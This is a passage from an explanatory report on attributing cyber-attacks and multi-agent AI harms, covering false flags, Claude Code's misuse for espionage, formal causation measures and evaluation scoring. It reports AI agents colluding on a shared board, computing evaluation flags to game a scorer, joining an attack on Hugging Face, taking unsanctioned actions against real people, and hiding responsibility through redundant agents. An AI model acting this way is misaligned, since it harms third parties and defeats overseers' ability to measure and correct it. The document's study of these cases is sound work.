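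Kaspersky then found another copy of the malware with a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built this copy after the attack had begun. They had also removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the false header.

Kaspersky's accounts differ on how soon it became suspicious. The technical post describes the match as "too good to be true" from the beginning. *The Olympic False Flag* says the researchers reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered it because the motive and some of the methods didn't fit.

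Clearing Lazarus didn't identify the real attacker. According to SBS, one Kaspersky researcher told reporters he was certain of the forgery but did not know who was behind the attack. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used the same privacy service and hosting company as Sofacy, another name for Fancy Bear, but did not conclude that Sofacy was responsible. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020.

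A false flag can also succeed after investigators expose it. The Cipher Brief suggests that, even if it doesn't fool intelligence agencies, the aim may be to make the public doubt all attributions and so weaken support for any response.

### Genuine tools in the wrong hands

Turla is a hacking group that many researchers believe is Russian. In January 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019 the NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) added that the tools had probably come from Iran. According to CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), Turla had broken into an Iranian hacking group's systems and was using that group's tools and servers.

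The evidence included the order in which different servers connected to the spying programs on victims' machines. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) reports that in some cases the program was installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers connected to it later. To connect, Turla must have had the Iranian group's cryptographic keys, and it probably had the control software too. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) adds that Turla could get the code to build "Iranian" tools of its own.

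The NCSC rejected the explanation that an Iranian ally had given Turla all this. The Next Web's *Russian cyber spooks piggyback Iranian hackers to spy on 35 countries* quotes its judgment that the tools' makers were "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with," Turla's use of them.

A victim who found Neuron and traced it to an Iranian server would have had two clues, both pointing to the wrong spies. The clues weren't independent, because Turla had taken the tool and the server from the same group. Examining the tool more closely wouldn't have helped, since it really was that group's.

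Agents can mislead investigators in the same way without intending to, as when agents at OpenAI reused a signing key that others had left behind. An investigator who relied on the key alone would have named the wrong agents.

### When a vendor accuses a state

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

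Anthropic could see more than a vendor normally can, because Claude was carrying out the attacks and much of the activity passed through Anthropic's systems. It could identify the accounts involved and ban them. But it concedes that it could see only how the attackers used Claude, and an account doesn't show which government its user works for.

The full report presents the Chinese connection as a fact and gives no evidence for it. A blog post by Anthropic with the same title assesses it "with high confidence". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

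- The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers.
- Its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- It worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. The evidence he described fits the conclusion but doesn't establish it. Rid and Buchanan note that working hours are easy to fake, and the Turla case shows that one group can use another's servers. Several such signs together are harder to fake than one, but outsiders can't tell how closely the servers matched.

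The critics asked for two kinds of detail. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, wanted indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' server addresses, so that other organisations could check whether they were also victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failures, which would help show what the AI had contributed. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and other partners.

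Neither kind of detail would have proved who employed the attackers, but the indicators would have let other investigators compare the servers with those of known groups. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained its method and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the finding, but said this didn't make the attribution wrong. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attacks, used the more cautious wording "likely China nexus".

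Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. A Chinese state group could use its own models, so it seemed odd to choose an American service that was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group might have wanted to be seen. Her doubt looks weaker now, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes what appears to be a Russian espionage group that also relied heavily on Claude.

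The 2026 report is also more open about its evidence. It publishes indicators of compromise and explains that the Russian attribution rests on an operator's language, methods and targets. It calls this attribution "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear. It also refers to the 2025 campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the original claim, though this may just be loose wording.

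### Who should decide?

The victim, the vendor, the state and an independent body each have different evidence and different weaknesses:

| Who decides | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Records of the attack on its own systems | Can't see the account behind the agent |
| Vendor | Accounts and model calls | Sees only its own service, and has a reputation to protect |
| State | Intercepted communications, informants, records it can demand | Often keeps its evidence secret, and has political interests |
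| Independent body | Whatever the others agree to share | Usually can't force anyone to share |

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues for the think tank RAND, proposed an independent organisation to attribute cyber-attacks. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* describes it as an international, non-governmental body of technical, legal and policy experts that would investigate incidents and publish the results. The proposal was partly a response to public distrust of official statements, even those from democratic governments.

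Such a body would answer the objection about interested accusers better than the one about secret evidence. It would have no spies or intercepts, so by Rid and Buchanan's reasoning it would struggle to identify the most careful attackers. If governments gave it classified material, it might have to ask the public to trust evidence that it couldn't publish.

In 2026, METR proposed that AI developers log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Outside researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four developers.

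RAND's investigators would look for an unknown attacker, whereas METR's would usually know whose agents were involved and would investigate why the agents acted as they did. METR's investigators would establish which models took part, whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. This would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to rerun the models. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

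METR asks for much more access than OpenAI gave it in the Hugging Face case. Developers' promises to cooperate may not be enough, because a developer has the most reason to refuse when the findings would be damaging. A legal duty to keep records and give investigators access would help, though only a state could impose it.

Different parties can make different decisions. A vendor can suspend an account quickly on moderate evidence if it can reverse the suspension and the customer can appeal. A public accusation needs stronger evidence, preferably checked by someone with no stake in the result.

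### Agents without a state or a motive

Spies and criminals usually have a motive, which investigators use to narrow the list of suspects. In the Olympic Destroyer case, investigators cleared Lazarus partly because the motive didn't fit. When an agent causes the harm, asking who would benefit can fail to identify who is responsible. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works, and it escalates to harassment. A customer who looked for someone with a grudge would not identify the company, because it has none.

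Motive is poor evidence of who ran an agent, so it comes later in an investigation of agents. Once investigators have the transcripts, they can ask why the agent acted as it did. Its instructions, its training and messages from other agents may all have contributed.

Skill and working hours are also weaker evidence than they used to be. Investigators could reason that only a few governments were capable of building Stuxnet, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind an operation. Agents can work around the clock, so any regular hours in the logs probably reflect the people supervising them.

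Grading confidence in each finding separately also works well for AI agents. METR could be nearly certain which agent had posted a message and much less sure why that agent had joined the attack. Comparing records can also expose a false tool call, much as it exposed the false header in the Olympic Destroyer malware.

If the operator cooperates, investigators may even be able to reach firmer conclusions about agents than about spies. An AI developer that has kept the transcripts, the model and enough of the original environment can share the transcripts and let investigators rerun the agent with one instruction removed. Foreign intelligence services don't hand over their officers' notes, and investigators can't rerun a spy operation to test the effect of one order.

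## When several agents contributed, which of them caused the harm?

Rerunning an agent with one instruction removed shows what it would have done without it. Formal theories of causation use the same kind of comparison, but usually remove a whole act. They apply after investigators have reconstructed who did what and need to determine which acts caused the harm.

Suppose the online shop also has three agents, A, B and C, that share files with its suppliers. A and B can each email a file only if C has approved it. C approves a file containing the customer list, A and B each email it to the same outside address, and the list leaks. C's approval and an email from either A or B would have been enough to leak it.

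### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If C had refused, neither A nor B could have sent the list, so C's approval is a cause. If A hadn't sent the list, B's email would still have leaked it, so A's email is not a cause. By the same reasoning, neither is B's. Under this test, C's approval is therefore the only cause, even though A and B sent the list.

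In overdetermination, several acts were each enough to cause the harm, so removing any one changes nothing. Pre-emption is a related problem in which one act causes the harm before a backup can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

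### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader test in 2001. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations that say how they depend on each other. For the leak, A, B and C each have the value 1 if the agent acted and 0 if it didn't, and the equation is

leak = C and (A or B).

An investigator can set any variable by hand and work out what follows. A set of acts X is then an "actual cause" of the harm if it meets three conditions:

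1. The acts and the harm both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a way of fixing some of the other variables, under which changing X would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The last condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

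Versions of the definition differ in which contingencies they allow. The original lets an investigator give the other variables values they never had. To test A, the investigator can suppose that B did not send the file. The leak then depends on A, so A's email is a cause, and by the same test so is B's. As a safeguard, the harm must still occur under the contingency if X keeps its actual value, no matter which variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.

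The safeguard isn't strict enough. In a case Halpern describes, one person loads a gun for a second person, who doesn't fire it. A third person loads and fires another gun, killing a prisoner. The original definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third hadn't. Halpern and Pearl tightened the safeguard in 2005, but other philosophers found further counterexamples.

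The modified definition of 2015 is simpler. It allows the other variables to be fixed only at the values they actually had. In symbols, the second condition becomes

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

which means that in the model M, with background conditions u, the harm φ does not happen if X changes to x′ while the variables in W stay at their actual values w.

Under this definition, C's approval is still a cause. A's email alone isn't, because B did send the file and the investigator may no longer imagine otherwise. The two emails are a cause only together, since changing both would have prevented the leak but changing either one alone would not, and each is therefore "part of a cause". Halpern sees an advantage in how the modified definition distinguishes this case from one where the leak needed both emails, in which each would be a cause by itself. The original definition gives the same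 answer for both cases.

The answer also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose the recipient's mail server discards duplicates, and A's email arrived first. The investigator can add a variable for whether each email was delivered, and hold B's at "not delivered", its actual value. Removing A's email then prevents the leak, so A is a cause and B is not. An investigator could therefore reach a different answer from a log of sent emails than from a log of delivered ones. Du and Chen (2026) make this check a separate step in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of robots and AI agents. They first drop any command whose effect never reached the state that produced the harm, then ask what would have happened without the remaining commands.

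The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. If two leaked copies are worse than one, A's email is clearly a but-for cause of the second copy.

Some harms occur only once the agents' contributions add up to a certain amount. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the modified definition counts the two companies as a cause only when taken together. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, although there would typically be legal reason to count the smaller one as well. Several agents that together overload a server would raise the same problem.

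### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree. An act that is a cause under the original definition gets

1 ÷ (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the harm depended on that act. The leak already depends on C, so k is 0 and C's degree is 1. It would depend on A if one thing were different, namely if B had not sent the file. A's degree is therefore 1/2, and so is B's.

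These degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares and can't be used directly to divide a bill for damages.

Sardianos and colleagues, whose *HANSARD* design adopts the modified definition, argue that the formula does not apply to that definition. The formula counts variables set to values they never had, which the modified definition forbids. Du and Chen avoid this problem by dividing 1 by the sum of the number of acts in the cause and the number of other variables held fixed. A belongs to a cause with two acts, and no other variable needs to be held fixed, so A again gets 1/2. The two ways of counting agree here but give different answers when B is only a backup.

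### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, does give each agent a share of responsibility for the harm. The investigator assigns a value to every set of agents, such as the harm that removing the set would have averted. Removing C would have averted the leak, so C alone has the value 1. Removing only A or only B would have averted nothing, but removing both would have averted the leak, so the pair also has the value 1.

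The investigator then imagines removing the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the agent whose removal first prevents the leak:

| Order of removal | Agent whose removal prevents the leak |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The shares are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, which add up to the whole harm. In general, with n agents and a value v(S) for each set S, agent i's share is

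Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in it.

The method also works when acts have uncertain effects. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second 60%. Neither brakes, and they crash. Even if both had braked, there was a 12% chance that neither would stop and they would crash, so the cars share responsibility for only the remaining 88%. To value a set of cars, Mu and Najib keep its behaviour as it was and assume that the others do their best to avoid a crash. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had a much better chance of stopping.

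### Blame and what agents could have expected

An agent that caused harm may deserve little blame if nobody could have expected the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore judge a group by what was reasonable to believe before it acted. They define the group's blameworthiness as the largest reduction in the probability of harm that it could have expected to achieve by acting differently, with an allowance for how burdensome that would have been. They then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the members.

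Suppose A's email program had been failing half the time, and all three agents knew this. On the day of the leak it worked. Judged beforehand, the chance of a leak would have fallen from 100% to 50% if only B had held back, but stayed at 100% if only A had. Leaving costs aside, the shares of blame are 7/12 for C, 1/3 for B and 1/12 for A, so B gets four times as much blame as A for doing the same thing.

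Another reason Du and Chen separate blame from causation is that an attacker can turn an innocent agent into a cause. A malicious agent might leak the customer list only on days when Planner posts its usual report, and cite the report as its reason. Planner's harmless report would then be a but-for cause of the leak, and a faithful rerun would confirm it. Du and Chen therefore call an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

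### When B is only a backup

Now suppose B watches A and sends the file only if A does not. C approves the file, A sends it, and B does nothing.

| Measure | Both A and B send | B sends only if A does not |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | C | C |
| Modified definition | C; A and B together | C; A |
| Degree, counting only changed variables | C 1, A 1/2, B 1/2 | C 1, A 1, B 0 |
| Degree, by Du and Chen's count | C 1, A 1/2, B 1/2 | C 1, A 1/2, B 0 |
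| Shapley shares, others free to react | C 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 | C 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 |
| Shapley shares, others held to what they did | C 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 | C 1/2, A 1/2, B 0 |

The but-for test still misses A, because B would have sent the email instead. Under the modified definition, the investigator can now hold B at its actual value of not sending. Removing A's email then prevents the leak, so the email is a cause by itself. Its degree is 1 if only changed variables count, since B doesn't change. Du and Chen's formula also counts variables held fixed, which adds B and gives 1/2.

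The last two rows differ most. If B is free to react, it has the same share as A even though it did nothing, because preventing the leak would have required switching off both. If B's behavior is held fixed at what it actually did, its share is zero. The second approach suits an investigator who wants to know what caused this leak. A developer who wants to prevent the next one also needs the first, because repairing A alone would leave B ready to send the file.

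### Agents that act over time

Real agents take many steps and choose each one based on what they can see at the time. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that both the but-for test and the modified definition can go wrong in this setting.

In this model, each agent gets a partial view of the situation at every step. It updates its "information state", which is everything it bases its decision on, and then acts. The agents' actions and chance together determine what happens next. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the investigator changes an action and keeps the chance events the same, as if replaying a board game with the same dice rolls.

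In one example of the difficulty, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin uses the first, and the victim dies. The victim would have survived only if the assassin had passed up the first opportunity and still not used the second. The but-for test therefore makes "did not poison the water the second time" part of the cause of death.

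In the other example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because it holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed, and an antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

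Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different procedure. The investigator finds a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, then checks whether each agent would still have been in the same information state when it acted. An agent's action is part of the cause if so, and only a contingency if not. The assassin's first poisoning is a cause, while the assassin's action at the second opportunity is a contingency because the assassin would have found clean water. The bodyguard is not in the set because changing only what the assassin did would have prevented the harm. In the version of the leak with a backup, A's email is a cause and B's inaction is a contingency.

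The paper also corrects a perverse incentive in degrees of responsibility, which is that persistence can reduce an agent's responsibility. Under Du and Chen's way of counting k, an assassin who would have tried again gets a degree of 1/2, while one with a single plan gets 1. The new measure leaves out an agent's own later attempts, so both assassins get 1. This correction could matter in practice because AI agents often retry after a failure. The measure can also include every cause in which an agent took part, not only the one that gives it the highest degree.

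To see how often the definitions go wrong, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 250 games of a team version of the card game Goofspiel, none of which the two agents won. Even a simple game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of causes and contingencies. In at least half of the games with 12 actions, the modified definition wrongly treated two or more actions as causes, and the but-for test wrongly treated three or more as causes. These are errors by the paper's own standard, which other philosophers may not share. In the most affected games, correcting them changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112 percentage points, depending on the measure. The typical change was smaller.

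The simulations tried every alternative and assumed that the investigator knew how each agent made decisions and what the chance events were. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) tested a search that uses limited computing power to examine the most promising alternatives. It almost always beat random and exhaustive search in three card games. When the chance events were unknown, they averaged over the possibilities. If the records contained too little information about those events, even unlimited computing power might not produce a good estimate.

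### Testing causes by replay

Nobody has equations that predict how a language model would respond to a missing message, so Sardianos and colleagues rely on replays. To make these possible, the system records the model versions, random seeds and tool results while it runs. When the investigator removes an agent or event, the other agents see that something is absent instead of getting an error message.

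The first test leaves the other agents free to compensate. If removing A's email makes B send the file, the list still leaks and A appears to make no difference. A second test, following the modified definition, holds chosen events as they were recorded. Suppose the investigator removes A's email, keeps B from sending the file, as recorded, and finds that the list does not leak in 90 of 100 replays (95% confidence interval about 83% to 94%). If the investigator declared a threshold of 50% in advance, A's email counts as a cause.

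The finding also gives the number of events that had to be pinned, which is one in this case. Investigators can't test every combination, so they state how many pinned events they allowed. If they find no cause within that limit, they may report only that and must not clear the agent.

Replaying a single agent can make a harmless step look important. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that keeps a run's early steps, redraws one step, and lets the agent continue, so every later step is redrawn too. Suppose an agent makes an unlucky choice at step eight. Redrawing harmless step two gives the agent another chance to choose well at step eight, so step two may look just as important as step eight. Testing steps one at a time also misses failures that two steps cause only in combination, so the method uses Shapley shares as well.

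Replays have practical limits. Du and Chen can repeat a run exactly only if the model weights are fixed and the server runs one replay at a time with no other work, because processing several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. With a vendor's hosted model, they can only estimate how often the harm recurs. A recording also has no results for tool calls that no agent made in the original run, so if B reacts to A's absence by looking up another address, the investigator has to invent the result. Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap in their design is the question of when a replay is valid.

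The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents. Exact Shapley shares for 20 agents require a value for each of about a million sets, so 100 replays per set would mean over 100 million replays. Sampling only some of the orders in which agents could be removed makes this manageable but introduces some error. For the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, testing only pairs would still take about 24 million replays. The problem remains even with good equations. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so no known method is fast for every large model. The original definition is thought to be harder still.

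### Spreading an act over many agents

Someone who expects an investigation could use overdetermination deliberately. If ten agents each send the same stolen file, no single email is a but-for cause of the leak. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering", and propose an index to detect it:

index = (harm averted by removing all agents − sum of the harm averted by removing each one alone) ÷ harm averted by removing all agents.

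| Case | Removing all | Removing each alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant agents | 1 | 0 and 0 | (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1 |
| A chain of two necessary steps | 1 | 1 and 1 | (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1 |
| The leak | 1 | C 1, A 0, B 0 | (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0 |

An index near 1 shows that the harm came from the combination of agents and that no single agent was decisive. An index of zero or below is supposed to show that individual agents could have prevented the harm. The leak has an index of 0 even though A and B are fully redundant, because C's decisive role cancels out their redundancy. A search for causes that removes one agent at a time would also miss A and B.

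This looks like a serious weakness, because an operator could hide ten redundant senders by adding an approval step. One such step lowers the index from 1 to 0, and another lowers it to −1, the value for a simple chain. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied cases that mix redundancy with necessary steps. Calculating the index for A and B alone would give 1, but the investigator would have to know which agents to group.

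Comparing each agent's Shapley share with the effect of removing that agent alone is more informative. The shares of A and B are each 1/6 larger than their individual effects, while C's is 1/3 smaller. These differences sum to the index, which is 0 here, but looking at them separately shows the redundancy.

Shapley shares can also be manipulated. With one sender and one approver, each has half the responsibility. With two senders, the approver's share rises to 2/3, and with ten it rises to 10/11, leaving less than 1% for each sender. Adding senders shifts responsibility onto whoever approved the file, who may have been deceived.

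Sardianos and colleagues also want to detect laundering before the harm happens. Their system would raise an alarm if several interchangeable agents could trigger a pending action and no single agent was on every path to it. The alarm would miss the leak, because every path goes through C. It could also go off constantly in systems that keep spare agents for reliability, because they fit the same pattern.

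### The 2010 flash crash

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was a test of whether good records settle questions of cause. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automated programs did much of the trading. Regulators could see which account had made each trade in the futures market where the fall began.

In a joint report that September, the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded that a large investor's program had started the fall by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The exchange, CME, objected that the investor's sales were only a small part of the trading.

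In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, and said he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea didn't settle whether the orders had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) that the large sale and the market conditions that day were enough to cause the crash without him. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used account-level records in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell.

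The formal theories help separate these claims. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, the crash would have happened without Sarao, so he fails the but-for test, although he may have made the crash deeper. Whether the high-frequency traders were a cause depends partly on whether slower traders would have bought in their absence. A test that lets the other traders react could therefore give a different answer from one that holds their actions fixed. Behaving as usual doesn't rule the high-frequency traders out as a cause, because ordinary behaviour can be a necessary part of a harmful combination.

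But the theories can't settle the dispute, because applying them requires a model of how traders would have responded to different orders, and that is largely what the experts disagree about. Account records show only how the traders responded to the orders that were placed.

### Comparing the measures with human judgment

Since the measures disagree, one way to choose between them is to see which best matches people's judgments. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues that compared human judgments with formal measures for agents acting in sequence. No measure matched people's judgments consistently.

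Earlier experiments suggest some reasons. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue that people consider how close an act came to making a difference, much as Chockler and Halpern's formula does, but also how important each contribution seemed beforehand, which the formula leaves out. In experiments by d'Eon and Larson, people who divided rewards among members of a group gave much more weight to what each member could achieve alone than the Shapley value does. If they divided blame the same way, C would probably get even more than 2/3.

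People may also judge an AI by its role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which a human sets an innocent goal and an AI chooses illegal means to achieve it. Participants saw the AI, which carried out the act, as more of a cause than the human. The measures applied to the leak give no extra weight to whoever acts last, and C, which only gave approval, scores highest on nearly all of them.

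Matching human judgment may be the wrong standard, because people can be biased or inconsistent. Mathematical properties don't settle the choice of measure either. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several methods and concluded that none is best, because some desirable properties conflict. An investigator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and say whether the other agents were free to react. Otherwise, a company with an interest in the outcome could choose to report A's share of the same leak as 0, 1/6 or 1/2.

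## Why does evaluation need attribution, and how well can it be automated?

Developers who test AI systems need to know which model or agent produced each success and failure. Otherwise, a score may measure something other than the system they meant to test. This use of attribution is narrower than dividing up responsibility for a harm.

### How a wrong attribution distorts a score

Suppose the online shop runs Planner and Cleaner on model X and Checker on model Y, and wants to replace the worse model. Forty test runs fail, 30 because of X and 10 because of Y. An automated judge reads the logs and names the right model 65% of the time, so it blames X for 30 × 0.65 + 10 × 0.35 = 23 failures and Y for the other 17. X caused three times as many failures as Y, but the judge's count makes the two models look fairly similar.

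The shop could score the team as a whole instead, but a team's score doesn't show which member failed or which one to improve first. Suppose Planner does its part correctly 95% of the time, Checker 70% and Cleaner 90%. If the task needs all three and their mistakes are independent, the team succeeds in 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 60% of runs. A flawless Checker would raise that to about 86%, and a flawless Cleaner only to about 67%.

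Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a coding agent may fail because of faults in the evaluation, such as ambiguous instructions, a broken environment or a test that gives inconsistent results. Counting these failures against the agent makes it look less capable than it is. If developers also use the results for training, they penalise the model for something it couldn't avoid.

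Hu and colleagues built AutoTriage, which uses an AI judge to separate agents' errors from defects in the task. The best version could run code and tests in a sandbox. It agreed with human reviewers at 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.929. Weaker judges attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent.

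Successful runs can also be misleading. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with web access may find a test's answers online during the run. The agent's score then partly measures its access to the answers.

### When one run affects another

Evaluators usually run a test many times and count each run as a separate trial. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) argues that this is justified only if earlier runs can't change the relevant conditions of later ones. If they can, evaluators have to include that influence in the analysis or treat the connected runs as a group.

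A file or password that one agent leaves behind can connect two runs. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discloses that agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, one of AISI's agents also left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used.

The Hugging Face incident had the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure its models' underlying abilities and meant to isolate the agents from each other. Instead, the agents exchanged help and requests, and some with identical tasks formed teams. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent had suggested a way to calculate the "flags", the secret strings that agents submit to prove they have broken into a target. Another agent later confirmed that the method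 worked.

METR believes submitting a calculated flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained it. If the agents had known this, one agent's discovery could have raised the score of every agent that read the board. Cooperation could also lower scores, since some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group and crashed or ended their runs.

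The rate of misconduct is just as hard to interpret. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined the attack. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, then rose quickly. The 90% therefore partly reflects what that agent posted, and neither figure measures how often a model working alone would attack.

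Treating the runs as independent also makes the result look too precise. With 533 separate trials, a rate of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 92%. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation r, the effective number of trials is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Even an r of 0.1 would make 533 agents equivalent to about ten independent trials, and the interval would widen to roughly 60% to 98%. Nobody has measured r for these agents. Because they all shared one board, it may be fairer to count the whole episode as a single trial.

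### The decisive error

Even when the runs are separate, someone has to find the fault in each failure, and reading long logs takes many hours. In automated failure attribution, an AI judge reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions defined this task in 2025 and published a dataset for it, Who&When.

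The judge has to find the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i, t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The action is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

This is a but-for test applied to single steps. If several steps pass it, the definition picks the earliest.

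Planner wrongly listed the shop's customer table for removal, Checker wrongly reported that nobody used it, and Cleaner deleted it. Correcting any of these steps would have saved the table. Planner's error was decisive because it came first, even though Checker's whole job was to catch such mistakes.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame Checker. It looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, it blames that agent.

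*DCFA* (2026) contrasts the decisive error with the errors labeled in two other datasets. AgentErrorBench marks mistakes that set off a chain of faulty reasoning, and TRAIL marks every error in a run. *DCFA* prefers the decisive error because it identifies the most useful place for developers to make a repair. That seems right if Planner's mistakes are rare and easy to fix. But if Planner often makes harmless mistakes that Checker is supposed to catch, repairing Checker would probably do more good.

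### The Who&When dataset

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes its two parts. For each of 126 logs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a different team of agents. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. The agents were doing general assistant tasks, such as looking up information. The CaptainAgent logs average 9 steps, and the Magentic-One logs average 29.

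Three people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Each was uncertain about 15–30% of their labels, and they settled doubtful cases by discussion.

The researchers tried three ways of using an AI judge:

- **Whole log:** the judge reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error.
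- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

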